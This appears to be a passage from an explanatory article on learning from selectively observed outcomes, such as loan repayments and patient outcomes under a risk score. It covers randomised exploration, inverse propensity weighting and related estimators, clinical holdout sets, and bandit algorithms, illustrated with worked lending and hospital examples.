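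Rodemann and colleagues advise an organisation in this position to keep using its original model for new people, and to use the later samples to estimate how strongly people react. This gives the tightest guarantee, but not necessarily the most accurate model. Hardt can recommend retraining because the stable-signal model specifies how predictions affect outcomes, whereas Rodemann and colleagues assume only that the reactions are limited in size. Their guarantee also doesn't cover drift from outside causes.

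## How does randomisation restore reliable learning?

The lender can obtain the missing repayment records for band B by approving a few of the band's applicants at random. Those few can represent the rest only if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, and the lender knows that chance and keeps it independent of anything missing from its records.

The hard threshold broke the first condition for band B, and the loan officers' unrecorded impressions broke the second for band C.

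*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the second condition with a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall success rate because doctors had mostly used it on small stones, which are easier to treat.

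An analyst who knows the size of each stone can compare patients with similar stones, but not if the factor that guided the doctors' choice of treatment is missing from the records. Assigning treatments by coin toss avoids this problem because the toss doesn't depend on anything about the patient. The treatment groups then differ in such factors only by chance, and these differences shrink as the number of patients grows.

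### Exploring policies

An exploring policy gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, and the crudest one approves each applicant with probability one half. It approves the same proportion of every kind of applicant on average, so the induced distribution is the same as the true one. But in court decisions it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip, which Kilbertus and colleagues consider unacceptable.

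Their Proposition 4 shows that such extreme randomisation is unnecessary. With enough data from any exploring policy, a lender can find policies whose profit is as close as it likes to the best possible. The proof uses policies that approve everyone the best policy would approve, and approve everyone else with probability 1/n. As n grows, the cost of the extra approvals shrinks towards zero. A lender can therefore keep approving applicants it expects to repay, and randomise only among the others.

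The selection doesn't strictly have to be random. Kilbertus and colleagues mention approving every nth applicant, which works if an applicant's place in the queue is unrelated to repayment. However, a loan officer who could see the counter might move a favoured applicant into a place that will be approved.

The chance of selection can also vary with the prediction. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) considers insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims and so may learn the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. In simulations, insurers using this strategy learned the true pattern over time, but there is no proof yet.

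First Macro Bank, a lender near Manila, randomised some loan decisions in 2006 and 2007, as Karlan and Zinman describe in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011). Its software scored applicants from 0 to 100, rejected those below 31 and approved those above 59. It approved applicants scoring 31 to 59 at random, with a 60% chance for scores up to 45 and an 85% chance for higher scores. Of 2,158 applicants, 1,601 fell into this middle range. The researchers wanted to measure how the loans affected borrowers, and the bank could use the repayment data to improve its scoring. The 166 applicants who scored below 31 had no chance of a loan, so the bank got no repayment data on them.

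The loan officers didn't know that the software's decisions were partly random, so they could not influence the draw. Even so, 351 of the 1,272 applicants the software approved never got a loan. Some withdrew, and in other cases officers found discrepancies in the application. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared applicants by the original draw, whether or not they got a loan. A scoring model can't do the same, because it learns only from loans that went ahead, so hidden factors could still affect which applicants it learns from.

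### Inverse propensity weighting

The propensity is the known probability with which a policy gave a case the decision it received. Let e(x) be the probability of approving an applicant with features x. Let D be 1 if the lender approves the applicant and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Inverse propensity weighting counts each approved applicant 1/e(x) times and each rejected applicant zero times, so an applicant contributes DY/e(x).

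For an applicant with features x and outcome y, D is 1 with probability e(x). The expected contribution is therefore

e(x) · y/e(x) = y

Averaging over all applicants gives E[DY/e(X)] = E[Y], the repayment rate the lender would see if it approved everyone. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws. This result requires both conditions. If e(x) were zero, the lender would be dividing by zero. If the chance of approval also depended on an unrecorded impression, it would differ from e(x) and the two would not cancel. The same argument holds with profit or a model's loss in place of Y.

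Suppose the lender keeps approving all of band A and now approves each applicant in band B with a probability of 5%. It can expect to grant 500 loans in band B, of which 375 are repaid. The estimated repayment rate is then 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.9 percentage points, which is about 2.6 standard errors above the 70% break-even rate. Chance would put the estimate below 70% only about 0.5% of the time, compared with 16% for a lender relying on 75 early records. The lender can then approve the whole band in the next round.

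Band B supplies only 500 of the 10,500 new records, or about 5%. Each of them gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so together they count as 10,000, and the band again makes up half of the training set. Weighting lowers the estimated share of all applicants who would repay from 89% to the correct figure of 82.5%. The lender can now also see that its old model's average prediction of 75% was too low.

A model that estimates each band separately doesn't need the weights, since 375 out of 500 is 75% with or without them. The weights matter when records from one kind of applicant affect the prediction for another. In the counterexample by Valdrighi and colleagues, everyone would repay, but the lender rejects the 90% of applicants with x = −1. If it approved 5% of them at random, it would get 450 records with x = −1 and 1,000 with x = 1 from 10,000 applicants. Fitted without weights, the model predicts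 a 31% chance of repayment for x = −1, so the lender would keep rejecting these applicants even though every one it approved had repaid. With a weight of 20 each, the 450 records count as 9,000, the best fit is θ = 0, and the lender approves everyone.

Some lenders have collected unselected records like these. Kreditech, a German company, granted loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them. These customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of those accepted in the normal way, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). Lenders without such a sample often guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, but Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that such guesses have only modest potential to improve a scoring model.

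### The price of small propensities

Weighting makes an estimate right on average, but large weights make individual estimates vary widely. If the lender makes a separate draw for each applicant in band B, it might approve 520 people instead of the expected 500. If 390 of them repay, plain weighting gives a repayment rate of 390 × 20/10,000 = 78%, although 75% of the borrowers repaid.

A self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight, here 520 × 20 = 10,400, rather than the number of applicants. This gives 75%. The table shows the standard errors of both methods for the 10,000 applicants in band B.

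| Chance of approval | Expected loans | Weight | Standard error, plain | Standard error, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 8.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 27.4 points | 13.7 points |

Self-normalising generally introduces a small bias because the total weight is random. With n cases, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

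Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that subtracting a fixed baseline from every outcome before weighting, then adding it back afterwards, is at least as accurate as self-normalising in large samples. Self-normalising is nearly equivalent to using the true answer as the baseline, which is usually not the best choice. In band B it is the best choice, so the lender would gain nothing by switching. Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalising as a convenient default for very small samples.

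Clipping limits the weights. In the version Bottou and colleagues use, any case whose weight reaches the limit is given a weight of zero. This makes the estimate too low if outcomes can't be negative, but the error has a known bound. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1 minus the average clipped weight.

With a limit of 10, for example, the lender would discard all its records from band B. Its estimate for the whole population would be 9,000/20,000 = 45%. The average clipped weight would be 0.5, so the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Bottou and colleagues report this range separately from ordinary sampling error because more data of the same kind reduces sampling error, while narrowing the range requires the lender to explore more of the decisions its policy rarely makes.

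A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction for every applicant and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. With f(x) as the prediction, each applicant contributes

f(x) + D(y − f(x))/e(x)

In band B, the old model predicts 60%, and the corrections add 15 points on average, which gives 75%. The standard error is 2.0 points, about half that of plain weighting, even though the model is badly wrong.

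In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) showed that the bias of the doubly robust method is the product of two errors, one in the model and one in the propensities. If either error is zero, the estimate is unbiased. Suppose the lender approved 5% of band B but its log records 4%, so that every weight is 25% too large. Plain weighting then gives an estimate of 93.75%, almost 19 points too high. The old model's estimate is 15 points too low. The doubly robust estimate is 78.75%, which is too high by 25% of those 15 points, or 3.75 points. In the paper's tests on nine public data sets, the doubly robust method had smaller errors than plain weighting and produced more accurate classifiers.

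### Recording the propensity at the time

The easiest way to get the propensities right is to record them when the policy makes each decision. By the time a loan has been repaid or has defaulted, the lender may have refitted its model and changed its exploration rate, and may no longer be able to work out what chance the applicant had of being approved.

The features have to be stored at the same moment. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns about logs that only point to a database, because someone may update the database later. In lending, such updates could undo the benefit of randomising, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score. If 100 of the 375 repayers in band B had moved up to band A by the time the lender assembled its training set, band B would show 275 repayers among 400 borrowers, or 69%. That is just below break-even, so the lender would reject the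 band again.

The same book lists other common faults, such as recording the wrong probabilities, accidentally feeding them to the model as features, losing outcomes, and attaching outcomes to the wrong decisions. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a production service designed to prevent such errors. The component that makes the random choice also writes the log entry, and when the outcome arrives, the service adds it to that entry.

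### Evaluating a policy that nobody has tried

Analysts can also use a log with propensities to estimate how a different policy would have performed. They weight each case by the new policy's probability of the recorded decision divided by the old policy's probability of it. This works only if the old policy had some chance of making every decision that the new one could make for that kind of case.

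The lender could use its log to evaluate a policy of approving everyone. Loans in band A have a weight of 1 and made $2 million. The 500 loans in band B made $25,000 and have a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so they count as $500,000. The estimate for the new policy is therefore $2.5 million, which is correct. Its standard error is about $194,000. This is nearly all of the uncertainty that matters when choosing between the current policy and the new one, because both treat band A the same way. For a policy of approving half of band B, the weight would be 0.5/0.05 = 10 and the band would contribute $250,000.

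Bottou and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on Microsoft's Bing search engine. An advertisement needs a minimum score to appear above the search results. For each page, the researchers multiplied that minimum by a random number, which averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected data from 22 million pages over five weeks and used weighting to estimate the number of advertisements, the number of clicks and the revenue that other settings would have produced.

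To check the estimates, they ran one of those settings, with minimum scores about 18% lower, on a second random set of pages. The results closely matched the prediction. The estimates were much less certain for settings outside the range the random multipliers had covered. Clicks and revenue on a third set of pages, which had no randomisation, did not differ significantly from those on the randomised pages. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a more recent simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the policy's score by about half a percent.

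The Bing estimates don't account for how users and advertisers would react to a change in policy. If users saw more irrelevant advertisements for months, they might learn to ignore them, and advertisers might change their bids. Weighting has the same limit in lending. It corrects for which outcomes the lender sees, but not for changes in who applies once people hear that applicants in band B can borrow.

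### Choosing what to randomise

Random approvals suit a lender that lacks outcome data, but a hospital whose own score affects outcomes may want to randomise something else.

| What to randomise | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | What happens to this kind of case under each decision? | Approve 5% of band B |
| Who gets a score | What would happen without the score? | Withhold the score for 10% of patients |
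| Whole sites | Does using the score improve outcomes? | Introduce the score in half the hospitals |
| The prediction | Do today's predictions change tomorrow's? | Add a small random amount to each score |

A holdout set would stop the score from alternating in the earlier example, where treatment cuts patients' risk from 50% to 10% and doctors treat only those with a score above 30%. Suppose that 1,000 such patients arrive in each period, and the hospital withholds the score for a random 100 of them and refits only on those. About 50 of these untreated patients have the bad outcome, so the score stays near 50% and doctors keep treating the other 900, of whom 90 have it. The total is 140 in each period, compared with an average of 300 under the alternating score. This is about 40 more bad outcomes than if all 1,000 were treated, and a larger holdout set would add more.

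A hospital can also run a model for all patients and log the scores without showing them to anyone. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this silent deployment. It shows how accurate the model is under existing care and how many alerts it would produce, but not whether acting on the alerts would help patients. Once doctors start to see the scores, it also stops providing data unaffected by the model, whereas a holdout set can keep providing them.

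Poursoltan and colleagues prefer randomised comparisons, where feasible, for testing whether a score helps patients. Randomising individual patients can make the score's effect harder to measure, because doctors who see scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units, hospitals or teams to use the model or not. This measures the combined effect of the score and how staff respond to it. During the trial, the groups without the score also provide outcomes that it has not influenced.

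Such trials are expensive and can take years, as Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may be out of date by the end. The precision of the results depends heavily on the number of sites, so a trial of thousands of patients in four hospitals may give a less precise estimate than one with the same number of patients in forty.

Adding noise to predictions answers a narrower question, which is whether a feedback loop exists at all. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, designed the method for large systems in which many models feed into each other and nobody can list every route by which a loop might form. The operator computes a prediction ŷ for each item, adds a small random number ν, and uses the sum. If feedback is linear with strength β, the next prediction for the same item is

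ŷ(next) = (what it would have been without feedback) + β(ŷ + ν)

Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's directly proves little, because they would be similar even without a loop. But ν is random and can affect tomorrow's prediction only through the loop, so the slope of a regression of tomorrow's predictions on ν estimates β.

The standard error is the natural spread of tomorrow's predictions divided by σ√n, where σ is the spread of the added noise and n is the number of items. If the natural spread is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, 100,000 items give a standard error of 0.016. Wager and colleagues reduce it by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's prediction explains. They also extend the method to feedback that is curved or jumps at a threshold.

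The pilot study was run offline, using a classifier from a working search engine that was about to be connected more closely to other models. The researchers took about 100,000 records from past logs, fitted the model to half of them and added artificial feedback to the rest. Half a dozen rules randomly raised certain features when the model's earlier prediction had been positive. Over five simulated periods, the method roughly recovered the shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction.

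Adding a small amount of noise to the predictions will not replace exploration. Band B's prediction of 60% is 10 points below the lender's threshold. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points would lift about 2.3% of its applicants over the threshold, giving the lender about 230 loans, each with a weight of 44. In a band with a prediction of 50%, the same noise would lift about 3 applicants in 100,000.

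## How much randomisation is enough, and what does it cost?

If the current model is right about band B, the lender will lose money on the 500 loans it grants there at random. More random approvals would make the next model more accurate, but more people would get a decision that looks worse by the current model's estimates. The best number of random approvals depends on how many later decisions the new information will improve.

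### The price of 500 loans

The average profit on a loan is $1,000 times the repayment rate minus 0.70, or $1,000 × (repayment rate − 0.70). If band B repays at 60%, as the model predicts, the 500 loans lose 500 × $100 = $50,000. If it repays at 75%, they earn $25,000, and the lender can then lend to all 10,000 applicants in the band and earn $500,000 in every later round.

Exploring can therefore be worthwhile even if the model is probably right. With one later round, it is worthwhile if the chance that band B's repayment rate is 75% is more than 8.7%. With ten later rounds, a chance of 1% is enough.

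The next table shows results for different numbers of exploratory loans, assuming that the lender opens the band if more than 70% of the sample repays.

| Exploratory loans | Loss if band B repays at 60% | Chance of missing band B if it repays at 75% | Average profit missed per later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 units | 12% | 62 units |
| 200 | 20 units | 5% | 26 units |
| 500 | 50 units | 0.5% | 2.5 units |
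| 1,000 | 100 units | 0.01% | 0.1 units |

Going from 100 loans to 500 is worthwhile, because it risks another 40 units and saves up to 60 in each later round. Going from 500 to 1,000 is harder to justify. If the two repayment rates are equally likely, the extra loans take more than ten later rounds to recover their cost.

Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derived the most profitable sample size for a similar problem in marketing. A company tests two versions of something on n customers each, then gives the better one to everyone else. If it has no reason to prefer either version beforehand, the best n is at most

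(s/2σ)√N

where N is the total number of customers, s is the spread of individual responses, and σ is how much the average response tends to vary between versions. When N is large, four times as many customers justify a test only about twice as large.

For a web page with 100,000 visitors, the best test size, estimated from past tests, was 2,284 visitors per version. A conventional significance test would need 18,468 per version and bring in 476 fewer clicks, because it shows the worse page to more people. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time, but mostly when the two pages perform almost equally well. In this example, making the test too large lost fewer clicks than making it too small by the same amount.

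### Drift and delay

Outside drift limits how long a finding stays useful. Suppose that after each round there is a 20% chance that changed conditions make the lender's finding about band B worthless. The finding then lasts five rounds on average and is worth 2,500 units. If the chance is 50%, it lasts two rounds on average and is worth 1,000. Faster drift justifies a smaller sample each time, but the lender has to sample more often, because without sampling it gets no records from a closed band and can't tell whether the band has improved.

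In Wei's model, where the repayment rate never changes, a lender that discounts future profit may eventually stop exploring. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that when the environment does change, the best learner commonly keeps exploring, and should favour information that stays useful for longer. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) presents an algorithm that prioritises information in this way.

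Drift matters more when results take longer to arrive. If the lender runs one round a year, waits three years for repayment, and faces a 20% chance of change each year, the finding has only a 51% chance of still holding when it arrives. This reduces its expected value from 2,500 units to 1,280. If the lender also makes 500 exploratory loans every year while it waits, it will have made 1,500 before it sees the first results, and could lose 150 units instead of 50.

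A short delay may do little harm. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) simulated an exploring algorithm over 50,000 rounds. When accuracy was the algorithm's only goal, average delays of up to 1,000 rounds reduced its accuracy by at most 0.05 points. But a delay of 1,000 rounds is only 2% of the simulation, whereas a lender may wait through several batches of applications.

Getting some outcomes early also helps. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) proved a limit on a model's error that depends on how many cases have delayed outcomes and how many have immediate ones. Each case with a delayed outcome counts as only a fraction q of a case, while randomly chosen cases with immediate outcomes count in full. If q were 0.4, 500 exploratory loans would count as 200, and getting early results for 100 of them would raise the total to 300.

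### How large should a holdout set be?

A hospital that withholds a risk score from some patients faces a similar trade-off. These patients can still get every treatment, as *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out, but their doctors have no score to guide them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, compared four strategies:

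- **Holdout:** before each update, withhold the score from a random group of recent patients and fit the next score to their outcomes.
- **No update:** keep using the first score.
- **Naive update:** refit the score to patients whose doctors used the previous one.
- **Alternative:** use any other method that leaves some average error however many patients there are.

They measured each strategy's cost as the number of bad outcomes beyond those that would occur with a perfectly accurate score. Their benchmark was an "oracle", an imaginary hospital that can see what patients' outcomes would have been under ordinary care without withholding the score from anyone.

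Without a holdout set, some error remains however large the population is, and it affects every patient. The total cost therefore grows at least in proportion to N, the number of patients per year. With a holdout set, it can grow more slowly. Suppose the hospital updates the score u times a year and holds out n patients each time. Leaving out constants, it pays for three things:

- doctors have no score for the held-out patients: nu
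- the score contains random error because its training set is small: N/n
- the score becomes outdated between updates: N/u

If n and u both equal N^(1/3), each of these costs is N^(2/3). No other choice gives slower growth, because making n or u smaller raises one of the last two costs, and making either larger without shrinking the other raises the first. With a million patients, n and u would both be 100 and each cost would be 10,000. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total cost would be only 100 times larger, so the cost per patient would be 90% lower.

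Few hospitals could refit a score 100 times a year. If the interval between updates is fixed, the cost of an outdated score grows in proportion to N for every strategy, including the oracle. The hospital then only has to balance n against N/n, which gives a holdout set of about √N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, if updates are frequent enough, the holdout strategy's cost approaches the oracle's as N grows, while the other strategies' costs stay higher.

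These results assume that the true risk drifts gradually but by a meaningful amount, and that patients arrive independently and at a steady rate. They also assume that the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm from using the score is proportional to that error. If the model has the wrong form, some error remains even with unlimited data, so the total harm under the holdout strategy also grows in proportion to N. The theorem also assumes that the hospital can fit each score to very recent patients, which is impossible if their outcomes take years to appear.

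A hospital cannot avoid randomising by learning from patients who were scored but not treated. The score influenced who went untreated, so these patients are not a random sample.

To choose the size of a single holdout set, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues minimise

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the number of patients in the holdout set plus those who will later get the new score. The average harm is k₁ per held-out patient and k₂(n) per later patient, where n is the number of patients used to fit the score. The learning curve k₂(n) often has the form an^(−b) + c, which falls quickly at first and then flattens towards c, the harm that would remain with unlimited data. At the best holdout size, the harm from holding out one more patient equals the total benefit to everyone who later gets the slightly better score.

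Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin can lower the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors give it only to women who seem likely to need it. The example imagines a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, a score refitted every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores. That makes N about 400,000, and the cost is the number of cases of pre-eclampsia.

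Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommended holding out 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which doesn't assume a particular form for the learning curve, gave 13,313. The two sizes led to almost the same expected number of cases over five years, 8,172 and 8,164. They did not have the score's original data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic data, so a hospital should repeat the calculation with its own records.

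The exact size of the held-out set is not critical, because the cost changes little around the minimum. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a set that is too large rather than one that is too small. Each unnecessary held-out patient adds a limited cost, but a set too small to train the score adequately makes it worse for everyone else.

The best holdout set takes up a larger share of a smaller population. If its size grows with the square root of the population size, a population 100 times smaller needs a holdout set only ten times smaller, so the share held out rises from 2.6% to about 26%.

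### Exploring under a limit on errors

A lender may be unable to accept heavy losses in one year even if exploration would pay off later. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit the false discovery rate, which in lending is the share of approved applicants who default. Their algorithm uses a model to decide whom to approve among the kinds of applicant it has observed often enough. For each other kind, it approves a limited number at random until it has observed enough of them to use the model.

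Let α be the limit and α_exploit the default rate allowed among approvals in the exploit region. If there are n_exploit of these approvals, the number of exploratory approvals is

n_explore = n_exploit · (α − α_exploit)/(1 − α)

This is the largest number that keeps the overall default rate within the limit even if every exploratory loan defaults. In the two-band example, the lender makes 10,000 loans in band A with a default rate of 10%. With a limit of 15%, it can add 588 loans in band B (10,000 × 0.05/0.85). If all of them defaulted, 1,588 of the 10,588 borrowers would default, which is 15%. The overall default rate would be 10.8% if 75% of band B borrowers repaid, or 11.7% if 60% did.

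The lender can choose which applicants to explore. Keswani and colleagues make the chance of selection rise with the model's prediction and, in some versions, also with a group's share of the explore region. The model eventually does nearly as well as the best model that respects the limit, provided that every kind of applicant keeps some chance of approval, the initial policy respects the limit, and each round brings enough cases.

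They tested the algorithm on two data sets, hiding the outcomes of rejected cases. The Adult Income data describe about 251,000 Californians, and the task is to identify those earning more than $50,000 a year. The German Credit data describe 1,000 borrowers. In both tests, a correct approval earned 200, a wrong one lost 500, and the limit was 15%. The table shows average revenue per round in thousands.

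| Method | Adult Income: revenue | Wrong approvals | German Credit: revenue | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, four versions | 71.5 to 74.7 | 15% | 6.4 to 9.4 | 11% |
| Refitting without deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 8.7 | 13% |
| Kilbertus and colleagues' exploring policy | 44.9 | 12% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Ideal model trained on complete data | 75.7 | 14% | 9.7 | 15% |

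The algorithm kept to the limit and came close to the ideal model on the Adult Income data. On the German Credit data, Kilbertus and colleagues' policy earned slightly more, but 24% of its approvals were wrong. The case for exploring over ordinary refitting is weak here, because the standard errors for the four versions, about 12 on the Adult data and 4 on the German data, were larger than any advantage over refitting. Two of the versions earned less than refitting on the German data. That data set also has only 1,000 borrowers, so the researchers had to reuse the same people across rounds.

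### Where to randomise

Giving every rejected applicant the same chance of approval is often wasteful. Suppose the lender also has a band D, with a predicted repayment rate of 30%. If the predictions are right, 500 loans in this band would lose 200 units, four times as much as in band B. The lender would change its decision only if the prediction for band D were more than 40 points too low.

*Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) calculates what an organisation gains by randomising only near its threshold. For example, a foundation that would otherwise give scholarships to the top half of its ranked students could decide by coin toss for a share Δ of students in the middle of the ranking. If the benefit of a scholarship rises steadily with rank, giving one to a student just below the threshold instead of one just above it loses little benefit.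 The loss increases with the distance between the two students, so the total loss grows as Δ². Compared with no randomisation, the precision of the estimated benefit is multiplied by 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²).

| Share decided by coin toss | Cost, compared with randomising everyone | Precision, compared with randomising no one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 1.36 times |
| 50% | 25% | 2.31 times |
| 75% | 56% | 3.43 times |
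| 100% | 100% | 4 times |

Randomising the middle half of students provides 44% of the possible gain in precision for a quarter of the cost of randomising everyone. The outermost quarter of students accounts for 44% of the cost but 19% of the gain. Owen and Varian assume that results arrive too late to adjust the experiment as it runs, which is also true of lending. But the foundation can observe how students do without a scholarship, whereas a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

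Randomising everyone is still the most informative design in that example. But *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) found that when people with higher scores must never have a lower chance of treatment, some designs can provide both more information and a larger immediate benefit than giving everyone the same chance.

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) applies the same idea to selective labels. The lender approves everyone above the threshold, approves people between the threshold and a lower limit with some probability, and rejects everyone below that limit. It adjusts both the threshold and the limit as it learns. Yang and colleagues proved that this can correct a biased estimate, but only if the lender already knows the shape of the score distributions and has to learn just one number,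 such as where the peak lies. In simulations, exploring at every score corrected the estimate faster and led to fewer errors in total, but more of those errors involved applicants far below the threshold. An earlier version of the method lost money in both of Keswani and colleagues' tests, so exploring only near the threshold does not by itself keep errors low.

The value of exploring a band depends on how much the lender already knows about it, as well as on its distance from the threshold. If a predicted repayment rate of 60% comes from 20 representative records, there is about an 18% chance that the true rate is above 70%. With 2,000 such records, that chance is almost zero, and the lender would gain almost nothing by exploring. This calculation covers only random error, so even 2,000 old records could be misleading if they came from an unusually bad year.

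The lender could also explore with small trial loans, which Yang and colleagues found correct a model more slowly but can cost less overall. If half the people who would default on a full loan repay a small one, band B's observed repayment rate is 87.5% instead of 75%, and the break-even rate is 85% instead of 70%. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, so the lender needs about 1,170 small loans to be as sure as it would be with 500 full ones. It must also know how many would-be defaulters repay small loans. If only 60% of band B would repay full loans, 80% would still repay small ones, and a lender that compares this figure with 70% instead of 85% will open the band by mistake.

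## How do online algorithms explore while they update?

So far the lender has decided in advance how many exploratory loans to make. An online algorithm decides case by case whether to explore, and updates its model after each outcome or small batch of outcomes. Updating does not replace exploring, because an update can use only the outcomes that earlier decisions revealed. A lender that rejects everyone in band B learns no more about the band by refitting every night than by refitting once a year.

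### Learning that stops too early

A greedy algorithm always takes the action that looks best on its current estimates. Suppose a clinic can remind patients of appointments by text or by phone. Patients turn up 75% of the time after a text and 60% of the time after a call, but the clinic doesn't know this, so it tries each method once. There is a 15% chance (25% × 60%) that the patient who got the text misses the appointment and the patient who got the call turns up. The estimates are then 0% for texts and 100% for calls, so the clinic calls the next patient. It updates the estimates after every appointment, but the estimate for calls can never fall to 0% because one call has already succeeded, so the clinic never sends another text. On average, 15 fewer patients per 100 turn up than if it had always texted.

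Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when a greedy algorithm can get stuck, for problems with finitely many possible models. They call a wrong model a "decoy" if the action it recommends is not the best one but gives, on average, exactly the reward the model predicts. Suppose the clinic believes that 60% of patients turn up after a call and 50% after a text, but texts actually work better than calls. It would then only make calls, and the results would keep confirming the 60%. If a decoy exists, a greedy algorithm has some chance of getting stuck on it permanently, though that chance may be tiny. If none exists, the problem is so easy that any reasonable algorithm succeeds.

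An algorithm can fail to find the best decision even when every decision produces data. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, studied a seller who refits a demand curve after each sales period and then charges the price that would be best if the curve were correct. They proved that, with linear demand and normally distributed noise, the seller's price may never approach the best one.

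Suppose the true demand at price p is 10 − p. Revenue is then p(10 − p), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. A seller who believes that demand is 4 − 0.25p will charge 8 and expect to sell 2 units. True demand at that price is also 2. Because sales match the forecast, the wrong curve is a stable point in the terms of performative prediction, and the seller keeps charging 8 and earning 16 per period.

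Den Boer and Zwart extended a proof about steering a system's output to a target, from Lai and Robbins's *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (1982). Lai and Robbins found cases where refitting after every observation can settle on a wrong setting, although simulations in 1976 had suggested that it would eventually find the right one. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) calls this "incomplete learning", a term that goes back to Michael Rothschild's work in 1974.

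Den Boer and Zwart's remedy is deterministic. The seller charges the price that looks best unless it falls in a forbidden range around the average of all past prices, in which case the seller charges the price that looks best outside that range. This keeps the price varying enough to reveal the slope of demand. The range shrinks as data accumulate, so the price still approaches the best one.

### Contextual bandits and regret

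A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which the learner sees a case, chooses an action, and observes only the result of that action. For the lender, the case is an applicant and the actions are approving and rejecting.

Regret is the total payoff lost compared with always having used the best policy. Over T cases it is

R(T) = Σ (expected payoff of the best action for case t − expected payoff of the action chosen)

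Rejecting an applicant from band B adds $50 to the lender's regret if the band repays at 75%, and approving one adds $100 if the band repays at 60%. The lender can't calculate its regret, because it doesn't know the true repayment rates. Researchers use regret to compare algorithms, mainly by how fast it grows. If regret grows in proportion to the number of cases, T, the algorithm keeps making the same mistakes, but if it grows more slowly, the average loss per case tends to zero.

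### Three algorithms, one decision

Suppose the lender has 10,000 repayment records from band A and 50 from band B. Borrowers repaid 9,000 of the band A loans and 30 of the band B loans, so the estimated repayment rates are 90% and 60%. If the break-even rate is 70%, a greedy lender approves band A and rejects band B. The most common exploring algorithms treat the next applicant from each band as follows.

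| Algorithm | Next applicant from band A | Next applicant from band B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Approve | Reject |
| ε-greedy, ε = 10% | Approve with 95% probability | Approve with 5% probability |
| Upper confidence bound | Approve (bound 90.6%) | Approve (bound 73.6%) |
| Thompson sampling | Approve, almost certainly | Approve with 5.9% probability |

Under an **ε-greedy** policy, the lender takes the action that looks better with probability 1 − ε and picks one of the two actions at random with probability ε. When ε is 10%, it approves 5% of band B and rejects 5% of band A. If the next applicant from band B gets a loan and repays it, the estimate for the band rises to 31/51, or 60.8%. The rejections in band A are wasteful, because the lender already knows that band's repayment rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Policies that randomise only among applicants the model would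 reject avoid these rejections.

**Upper confidence bound (UCB).** The lender acts on the highest repayment rate that is still plausible. With a 95% interval, this bound is

estimate + 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate)/records)

Band B's bound is 60% + 13.6% = 73.6%, which is above 70%, so the lender approves the applicant. A band with the same 60% estimate but 1,000 records would have a bound of 63%, so the lender would reject the applicant.

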